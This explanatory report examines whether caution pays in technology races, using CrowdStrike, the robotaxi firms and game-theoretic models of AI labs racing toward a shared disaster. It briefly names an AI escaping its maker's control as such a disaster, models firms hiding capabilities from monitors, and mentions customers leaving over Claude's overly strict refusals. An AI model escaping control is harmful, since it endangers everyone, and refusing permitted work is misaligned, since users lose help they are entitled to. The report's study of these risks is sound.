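On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, including those of airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The update told CrowdStrike's software how to recognise new kinds of attack. It contained 21 pieces of information where the software expected 20, and the company's tests had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike sent this type of update to all its customers at once. Sending it to a few machines first would have revealed the fault within minutes and delayed everyone else's protection against new attacks by only hours. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases after the outage.

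CrowdStrike kept almost all its customers after the outage. Its retention rate, measured by subscription value, was about 97% in the following quarters, less than a percentage point lower than before. New business fell more sharply. The company added $153 million of annual subscriptions in the quarter to October 2024, compared with $223 million a year earlier. Total annual subscriptions grew by 32% in the year to July 2024 and by 20% in the following year, to $4.66 billion. They reached $4.92 billion in October 2025, up 23% on a year earlier.

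Customers had reasons to stay besides satisfaction. Replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky, and CrowdStrike offered extra products to those who renewed. Its contracts limited what most customers could claim. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike reported outage costs of roughly $95 million over the next three quarters, less than 2% of that sum, although Delta Air Lines was still suing it.

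CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% on the day and by more than a third within about two weeks, but by early 2025 they had risen above their old price. An event study that used the first two weeks would have estimated K at roughly $30 billion, far more than later results suggest.

Changing who pays for losses can change how careful firms are. Anderson described how American banks, which had to prove a customer wrong about a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, suffered much less fraud than British banks, which did not. The American banks also spent less on security because they used the money more effectively.

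### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Although a company can update every driverless car in its fleet overnight, it cannot reverse deaths that the cars have already caused. In the model above, this keeps r low and removes much of the reason to launch early.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Uber | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | Driver assistance on sale from 2015 |
| First public rides with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | 2022 | None | 2025, with a safety monitor aboard |
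| Outcome | 13 operating areas by November 2026 | Robotaxi funding ended in 2024 | Unit sold in 2020 | Still competing |

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her but had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. It had also recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and the employee in this car was watching a video.

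Uber stopped road tests for nine months after the crash. In April 2019 investors still put $1 billion into its self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020 for stock worth about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides, and Uber was getting rid of businesses that lost money. The crash contributed to the exit but was probably not the only cause.

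Uber kept its position in ride-hailing after leaving the race. People in Austin and Atlanta now book Waymo's cars through Uber's app. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 500 cars in those two cities (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.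 It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

Cruise was spending more than $2 billion a year before the crash. If six more months of testing before expanding had cost $1 billion, and a serious failure put a $10 billion business at risk, the delay would have been worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points. Telling the DMV about the dragging would have taken no extra time.

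Tesla's record suggests that companies that move hastily do not always lose. In about 2012 Google tested a system that drove on motorways while a person supervised. It dropped the idea after cameras caught employees napping and putting on make-up at the wheel, and so left that market to others. Tesla launched a similar product, Autopilot, in 2015. American regulators later linked it to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused it, and in 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over one death. Tesla still sold millions of cars with the feature, and was worth over $1 trillion by the end of that year.

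Tesla has been slower to offer rides without a driver. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that it would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet and an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began removing these employees in January 2026. In the San Francisco area, it started with employees at the wheel because it had no permit to carry the public without a driver. By the autumn of 2025, the Austin cars had driven about 250,000 miles and had a handful of crashes, which is too little data for a useful comparison with Waymo.

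### Waymo's record

Waymo began as a Google project and is now a separate company owned mostly by Google's parent, Alphabet. It gave its first public driverless rides in a suburb of Phoenix and took three more years to start charging for them in San Francisco. It began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after nearly two years of driverless freeway tests with employees.

Waymo's expansion has since sped up. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, and by February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved its expansion across 18 counties. In September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By November, it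 had 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best independent evidence on safety in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to Carrier Management (2026).

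Waymo's more recent figures cover 271 million miles. The company says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (reported by Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way, because at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

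Waymo's cars repeated a fault despite a good average record. Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026, after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones. Waymo had already stopped using freeways, and it stayed off them for more than two months.

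This pause is one of the few safety steps in the industry whose effect on sales is partly visible. Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, according to Hubbard's figures. If rides would otherwise have stayed at April's level, Waymo lost about 375,000 of them over those two months. That probably overstates the pause's effect, because freeways began to reopen at the end of July and demand may fall in summer anyway. In September, with freeways open again, weekly rides were 8% above the April peak. The passengers who left could return to human drivers, but no other driverless service was large enough to take many of them. The same pause could have done more lasting damage if Cruise had still been running hundreds of cars in San Francisco.

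Patches that are cheap to send can still take months to get right, and the June repair evidently didn't solve the problem. In November the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and had no final fix when it filed the recall. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a second recall dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

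### How much of Waymo's lead caution explains

Waymo's caution alone may not explain why it won, because it also started four years before Cruise and six years before Uber. This head start let it test for longer than either and still launch first. A newcomer that copied its pace in 2015 would have been far behind.

Waymo has also had the money to wait. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reported. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Few companies could lose money for 17 years and still attract that much funding. But money alone can't explain the result, since Cruise failed despite GM's $10 billion.

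Technology is harder to separate from caution. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Paying for the extra sensors is a form of caution because they make the system safer, but they may also make the cars better at driving.

Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco come closest to a fair comparison. On the same day in August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, and both had wealthy parent companies. By that autumn Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and Waymo about 7 million. If both had the same risk of a freak accident per mile, the chance that the first one would happen to Cruise was about 42%, so the crash alone is weak evidence that Cruise was less careful. The fact that its car drove on with a woman underneath, and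 the company's false report, are stronger evidence.

Waymo then grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to about 400,000 by February 2026. Its caution contributed to that growth by keeping its permits and reputation intact. The failure of Cruise, its closest competitor, also contributed, but Waymo could not have counted on that when it chose to go slowly.

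## Models of AI races in which one disaster harms every firm

When Cruise failed, Waymo lost a rival and kept its own business. Some AI researchers fear a *shared disaster*, a failure by one firm that destroys or damages the business of every firm in the race. For instance, an AI system could escape its maker's control and do harm on a vast scale.

A shared disaster changes whether caution is profitable, because a careful firm can still be ruined by its rival. Suppose two firms are each worth $10 billion, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy both. Their chance of survival is 81%. If one firm eliminates its own risk, that chance rises to 90%, which is worth $900 million to that firm and the same amount to its rival, which pays nothing. Caution is worth less to a firm when its rival takes more risk. If the rival's risk were 50%, the same safety step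 would raise the chance of survival only from 45% to 50%, which is worth $500 million to the firm.

In these models, unlike in the patent races, the rival has its own reason to slow down, because winning is worthless if disaster follows. Economists disagree about how much this shared interest can slow a race.

### Races decided by a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much a team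 minds losing.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level z. The follower could win by choosing a safety level just below z − Δ, but it would rather let the leader win if z(1 − e) is at least z − Δ. The leader's safety level therefore can't exceed Δ/e. When e is 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. If the follower minds losing only half as much (e = 0.5), a leader with a lead of 0.1 can double its safety level to 0.2.

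Armstrong and his co-authors found that risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This result depends partly on their model's rule that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assumed instead that a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects, because rivals can be more careful if they learn they are far apart but become less careful if they learn they are close.

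In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and that the chance of avoiding disaster equals the proportion of all resources spent on safety. With N equal firms, each does best by spending (N − 1)/N of its budget on speed. That is half with two firms and three quarters with four, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from one in two to one in four. With more firms, each has more of the prize to win from its rivals and less influence over the total risk.

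Each firm in these models makes one choice and can't respond to what its rivals do, so a leader that pauses can't see whether any of them follow.

### Rushing a launch, or waiting for a rival to go first

Choi and colleagues model the decision to launch an AI product that may be unsafe. If a product causes a disaster, the firm at fault pays for it and a rival with a safe product then has the market to itself, so the firms don't fully share the harm. But their risks are correlated, because AI developers often build their systems in similar ways.

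Two firms compete over two periods. Each can launch immediately, or test its product in the first period and launch in the second. A product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker L before it is withdrawn. If both firms are in the market, they split these amounts. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps a share k, more than half, after the rival launches.

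Suppose first that testing reveals every fault, and that both periods count equally. The decision then depends on two quantities:

E = (1 − λ) − λL

G = (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

E is the expected first-period profit from launching without a test, and G is the later gain from having launched first. The correlation between the firms' risks, ρ, runs from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones. If E is negative, the firms would earn the most in total if both tested first. But if G is larger than that expected loss, both launch untested. If G is between half the loss and all of it, each firm launches early only if it expects the other to, because two firms that launch together share the loss. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.

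For example, if λ is 0.2 and L is 4.5, an untested launch loses 0.1 on average.

| First firm's later share | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Both test first | Both test first |
| 60% | Either outcome | Either outcome |
| 65% | Either outcome | Both rush |
| 70% | Both rush | Both rush |

Correlated risks encourage firms to rush because they make it more likely that both products are safe. If both are safe, both firms will be in the market later, which is when a head start is valuable.

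Weaker tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose that the risks are identical, λ is 0.25, the first firm keeps 60% and testing catches three quarters of unsafe products. A firm that launches alone makes 0.075 on average, while its rival makes 0.30 because it learns from the launch whether its own product is safe. If both wait, each makes about 0.13. Neither wants to go first, although their combined profit would be 0.375 if one did and only 0.26 if both wait. As the technology gets riskier, the firms go from launching too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, waiting is best for them.

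This second problem would disappear if one disaster destroyed every firm, because none would survive to profit from the lesson of a rival's failure.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Only progress creates danger, so once both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning.

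Suppose a month of progress raises a firm's profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%. The hazard rate starts at 1% a month and doubles every year. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop after two years, when the hazard rate reaches 4%. Beyond that point, a firm would rather stop than advance alone, so each can stop knowing that the other will too.

If the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose the end of the first year, because profits grow by only 2% a month when both advance. Competition keeps them advancing for a second year, which carries a 29% chance of disaster, even though each firm sees everything and neither wants to be ruined.

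Racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses profit to its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to arrive as an unchecked race takes to end in disaster. The threshold is so high because the firms place a high value on safe future profits.

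Distrust is more dangerous. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The outcome then depends on how the average delay before a stop becomes known compares with the average time to disaster in an unchecked race.

| Average delay in the news | What two willing firms may do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 times as long | Stop together immediately, or never stop |
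| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 times | Never stop |
| Less than about 0.56 times | Usually stop, because stopping first now pays |

When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, the outcome at first gets worse, because a firm loses less by continuing to race while it waits for proof. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the news arrives faster still. The exact figures come from illustrative numbers, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a little more monitoring always helps.

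### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, as real firms can. The model also includes safety research, which progresses on its own at a fixed speed g, between zero and the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once capability exceeds that limit, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

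The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, a firm that is behind catches up, a leader may wait for it, and once they are level at the safety limit they advance together at speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so when both advance together, each firm's profit grows at α − β.

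The danger of racing changes over time, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety limit worth exactly what it is worth. Call this h, and let r be the discount rate. For each dollar of current profit rate, the two patterns are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth both firms give up by slowing down together. Below that threshold, the firms can't sustain pacing permanently, because either one can do better by racing, whatever its rival does.

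A second threshold, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If α is 4% a month, β is 3% and safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed, the thresholds are 0.5% and 2%.

| Effective hazard per month | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing only |
| 0.5% to 2% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 2% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the claim that a firm can't afford to slow down can be self-fulfilling. Above 0.5%, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither gains from slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless. Faster safety research reduces the growth that firms sacrifice by pacing. If g rose to three quarters and the hazard stayed the same, both thresholds would halve. A leader that starts far beyond the safety limit may keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for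 safety to catch up.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new models affect its profit and the risk of disaster only after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead its rival can never close, because the rival can't go faster than full speed. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 2% a month, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about four and a half months if the hazard rate is 0.6%, and nearly two years if it is 1%. So secrecy threatens pacing most when firms have only slightly more to gain from pacing than from racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators monitor internal models, which would shorten the lag.

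### How much a race speeds up development

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs go through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable throughout the period. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out the future value of all three. If none occurs, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

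| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the table sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise the labs' combined value. It does not count benefits to customers or harm to everyone else.

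The 18 months and the 69 months have different standing. Gan took the first as an input and calculated the second.

| Where the numbers come from | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The scenario in Lifland and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* | Three labs, an 18-month race, a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 40% under a strict safety regime |
| Gan's own assumptions | Racing labs spend 50% of computing on capability research and 5% on safety; computing power doubles every six months; the prize is half of the labs' combined value; the discount rate is 3% a year |
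| Fitted to match the numbers above | How fast safety knowledge grows, and how much a head start improves a lab's odds |

The calculation therefore shows how much slower the labs in this scenario would choose to go if one rule bound them all, but not that real labs are racing four times too fast.

Large cuts in research cause surprisingly short delays in the model. If a lab spends x% of its computing on capability research, its takeoff lasts T months, where

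2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the share of computing used for research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because progress depends on the square root of research computing and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Gan's formula for the prize implies that a lab finishing 4.1 months after two rivals that tie has a 27% chance of winning, instead of the 33% it would have if all three tied. That drop, which is s in the profit test, would be about 6.5 percentage points.

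The labs in Gan's model race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because each wants the prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab count all the danger it adds closes only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the reduction. The contest's contribution averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan set the strength of the contest to make labs spend 50% on research, so the calculation can't test whether prizes matter that much in reality.

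When one lab restrains itself, it achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if a rule applied it to every lab. The middle column below is calculated from Gan's formulas, and the other figures are his.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Catastrophe risk if it acts alone | Catastrophe risk if all do the same |
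|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that cuts its research to 10% loses about 14 points of its chance of leadership and lowers the risk of disaster from 75% to 68%. Among these models, this result most clearly supports the labs' claim that a lab slowing down alone gives up a lot and achieves less than a common rule would. But the drop in risk still matters, and rivals respond by slowing down slightly. Gan shows that rivals can instead speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

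Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share. That conclusion follows almost directly from how he represents the accord, and he doesn't model how well the audits might work. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, but the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

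The race also speeds up with more labs. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing on research and take almost 28 months, while four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and take under 15 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common-rule pace. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late and leave out some research, and that foreign rivals can also use them.

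### An experiment with a race

Models assume that firms calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how 338 people recruited online played a racing game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

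The researchers' two main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. Among level players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 84% to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. After a round in which both played safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

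A setback in this game also hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to a rival's haste, but not about whether the fear of a shared disaster would restrain them. The players had no boards, investors or safety teams to answer to.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether greater danger slows a race. In *Racing to Ruin* it does, because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that this result reverses if the danger comes from having the technology and remains after firms stop. A severe but constant risk then gives firms no reason to stop, and a higher background risk makes them race for longer because they have less to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* existing systems also stay dangerous during a pause, but pausing is still worthwhile because safety research eventually catches up. Gan's results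 also depend on safety knowledge growing with time. Without that growth, his labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. An argument for a pause based on these models therefore needs evidence that safety research would make useful progress during the pause.

The two models also differ on transparency. Knowing rivals' capabilities makes Armstrong's teams less safe on average, but it helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly, so they can use it to check that a rival is still holding back, and speed up if it isn't. Secrecy makes Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms less hasty, but those firms have no agreement that secrecy could undermine.

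Gan's labs respond weakly to one lab's restraint, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms may match it completely. Each of Gan's labs fixes one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't later reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both, which makes restraint possible without a common rule. But in the middle range of risk, their model can't predict whether firms will pace or race, because that depends on what each expects of the other. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, tending to copy an opponent's last unsafe choice.

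## What happened when AI developers held back

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of leading. AI developers have held products back several times since 2022, for anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year. The 2022 delays are the most informative because customers have since had years to settle on a supplier. The autumn 2026 delays are too recent to show a lasting change in market share.

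### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google announced LaMDA, a system that could hold a conversation, in May 2021, but let outsiders try only a few limited demonstrations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees two weeks later that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT.

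Caution explains only part of the wait. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at those ads. That put Google in the position of Reinganum's incumbent, which has less reason to hurry because its new product would replace its old one. LaMDA may also not have been good enough to release in 2021. Safety concerns could account for anywhere from a few months to nearly two years of the delay.

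Google also lost employees by holding back. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left in 2021 after failing to persuade the company to release it, and founded the chatbot firm Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought both men back.

When Google did hurry, it released an advertisement for Bard in February 2023 that showed the chatbot giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in value in a day, though its shares had recovered by May. Microsoft moved faster and put an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine six weeks before Bard opened. Bing's share of searches worldwide still rose by less than one percentage point that year, so the head start gained Microsoft very little against a search engine that most people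 used by default.

### The first Claude, and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023. By waiting, it gave up roughly half a year before ChatGPT's release in which it might have had the first popular chatbot, and another three and a half months afterward.

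A rival's restraint did not slow OpenAI. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first.

OpenAI was also holding back a better model, GPT-4. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, and released it on the same day as Claude. In the meantime, ChatGPT ran on an older model and still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. No rival was selling anything as good as GPT-4, so s was close to zero, and OpenAI probably lost some revenue by waiting but no market position.

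### Whether the lost lead lasted

Two sets of estimates show where the three companies stood about three years after ChatGPT's launch. The analytics firm Similarweb counts visits to chatbot websites. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on AI models. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its figures may be biased.

| | Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | Business spending, 2023 | Business spending, 2025 |
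|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 22% | 7% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 12% | 40% |

Google recovered its technical position. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3, three years after Google had reportedly done the same over ChatGPT. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Google was still at the frontier in November 2026, when its AI division, Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement for a further leap in Gemini.

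Google's market position recovered less. Gemini had about a third as many web visits as ChatGPT in January 2026, whereas Urban and colleagues' formula gives the second brand 71% as much share as the first. The gap is closing, as ChatGPT's share has fallen from 87% a year earlier. Web visits leave out people who use Gemini on their phones or inside Google's search engine. Bard also began as the weaker product, so some of the gap reflects quality rather than the 16-week delay.

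Anthropic never caught up among consumers, but Menlo estimates that it came to lead among businesses, despite launching last or nearly last. A person who has got used to one chatbot has little reason to try another, but a company that pays by the word can test several models on its own work and send the next job to whichever does best. If this explains the difference, a delay does lasting damage mainly when it lets many new users get used to a rival's product first, as happened with ChatGPT in the winter of 2022.

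### Four months with Mythos

The 2026 episodes involve firms that already had customers and products on sale.

| What the company held back | For how long | What it kept selling | Rival launches nearby | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos-class models | About 4 months | Earlier Claude models | New versions of GPT-5 | None visible |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | No end date announced | ChatGPT and its service for developers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Too early to tell |
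| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 came 2½ to 7 weeks after the planned date | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic: training of its next models | At least 6 weeks | Existing Claude models | GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks before | Too early to tell |

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. In April it gave a preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and in June it made a model of that class generally available, with stronger safeguards against hacking. In October, Amodei said of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026).

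Independent evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had a lead to lose. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the gain in finding flaws was less clear. By October, eight months after February, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The general public could therefore buy Mythos for only about half the time that Anthropic was clearly ahead of GLM in this skill.

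Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, reached $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. The growth rates Fortune gave imply the revenue figures for earlier quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Anthropic only, from February | About $4.7bn | |
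| April to June | Selected partners; everyone from June | About $11.6bn | 144% |
| July to September | Everyone | $17bn | 47% |

Anthropic withheld its best model from most customers for much of the quarter in which its revenue grew fastest. Growth might have been even faster without the restriction, but Anthropic gave up part of its technical lead without visibly losing market position. This can happen when a company's older products are good enough to keep selling.

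Safety may not account for all four months. Serving a large model to the public takes a great deal of computing capacity, and according to the filing, Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that short of capacity might have had to limit a new model's release even without safety concerns.

Caution can also continue to hurt a developer's market position after release. Anthropic's models pass certain risky requests to a weaker model. When OpenAI compared a later model with Claude Fable 5.2, it noted that Fable's results on one test left out nine tasks for this reason. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Claude's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A longer lead would not bring back the customers who are leaving because of what the product refuses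 to do.

### OpenAI's autumn

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model it had slowed in August had critical hacking abilities, a rating it had never given a model before. GPT-6 Astra went on sale two days later.

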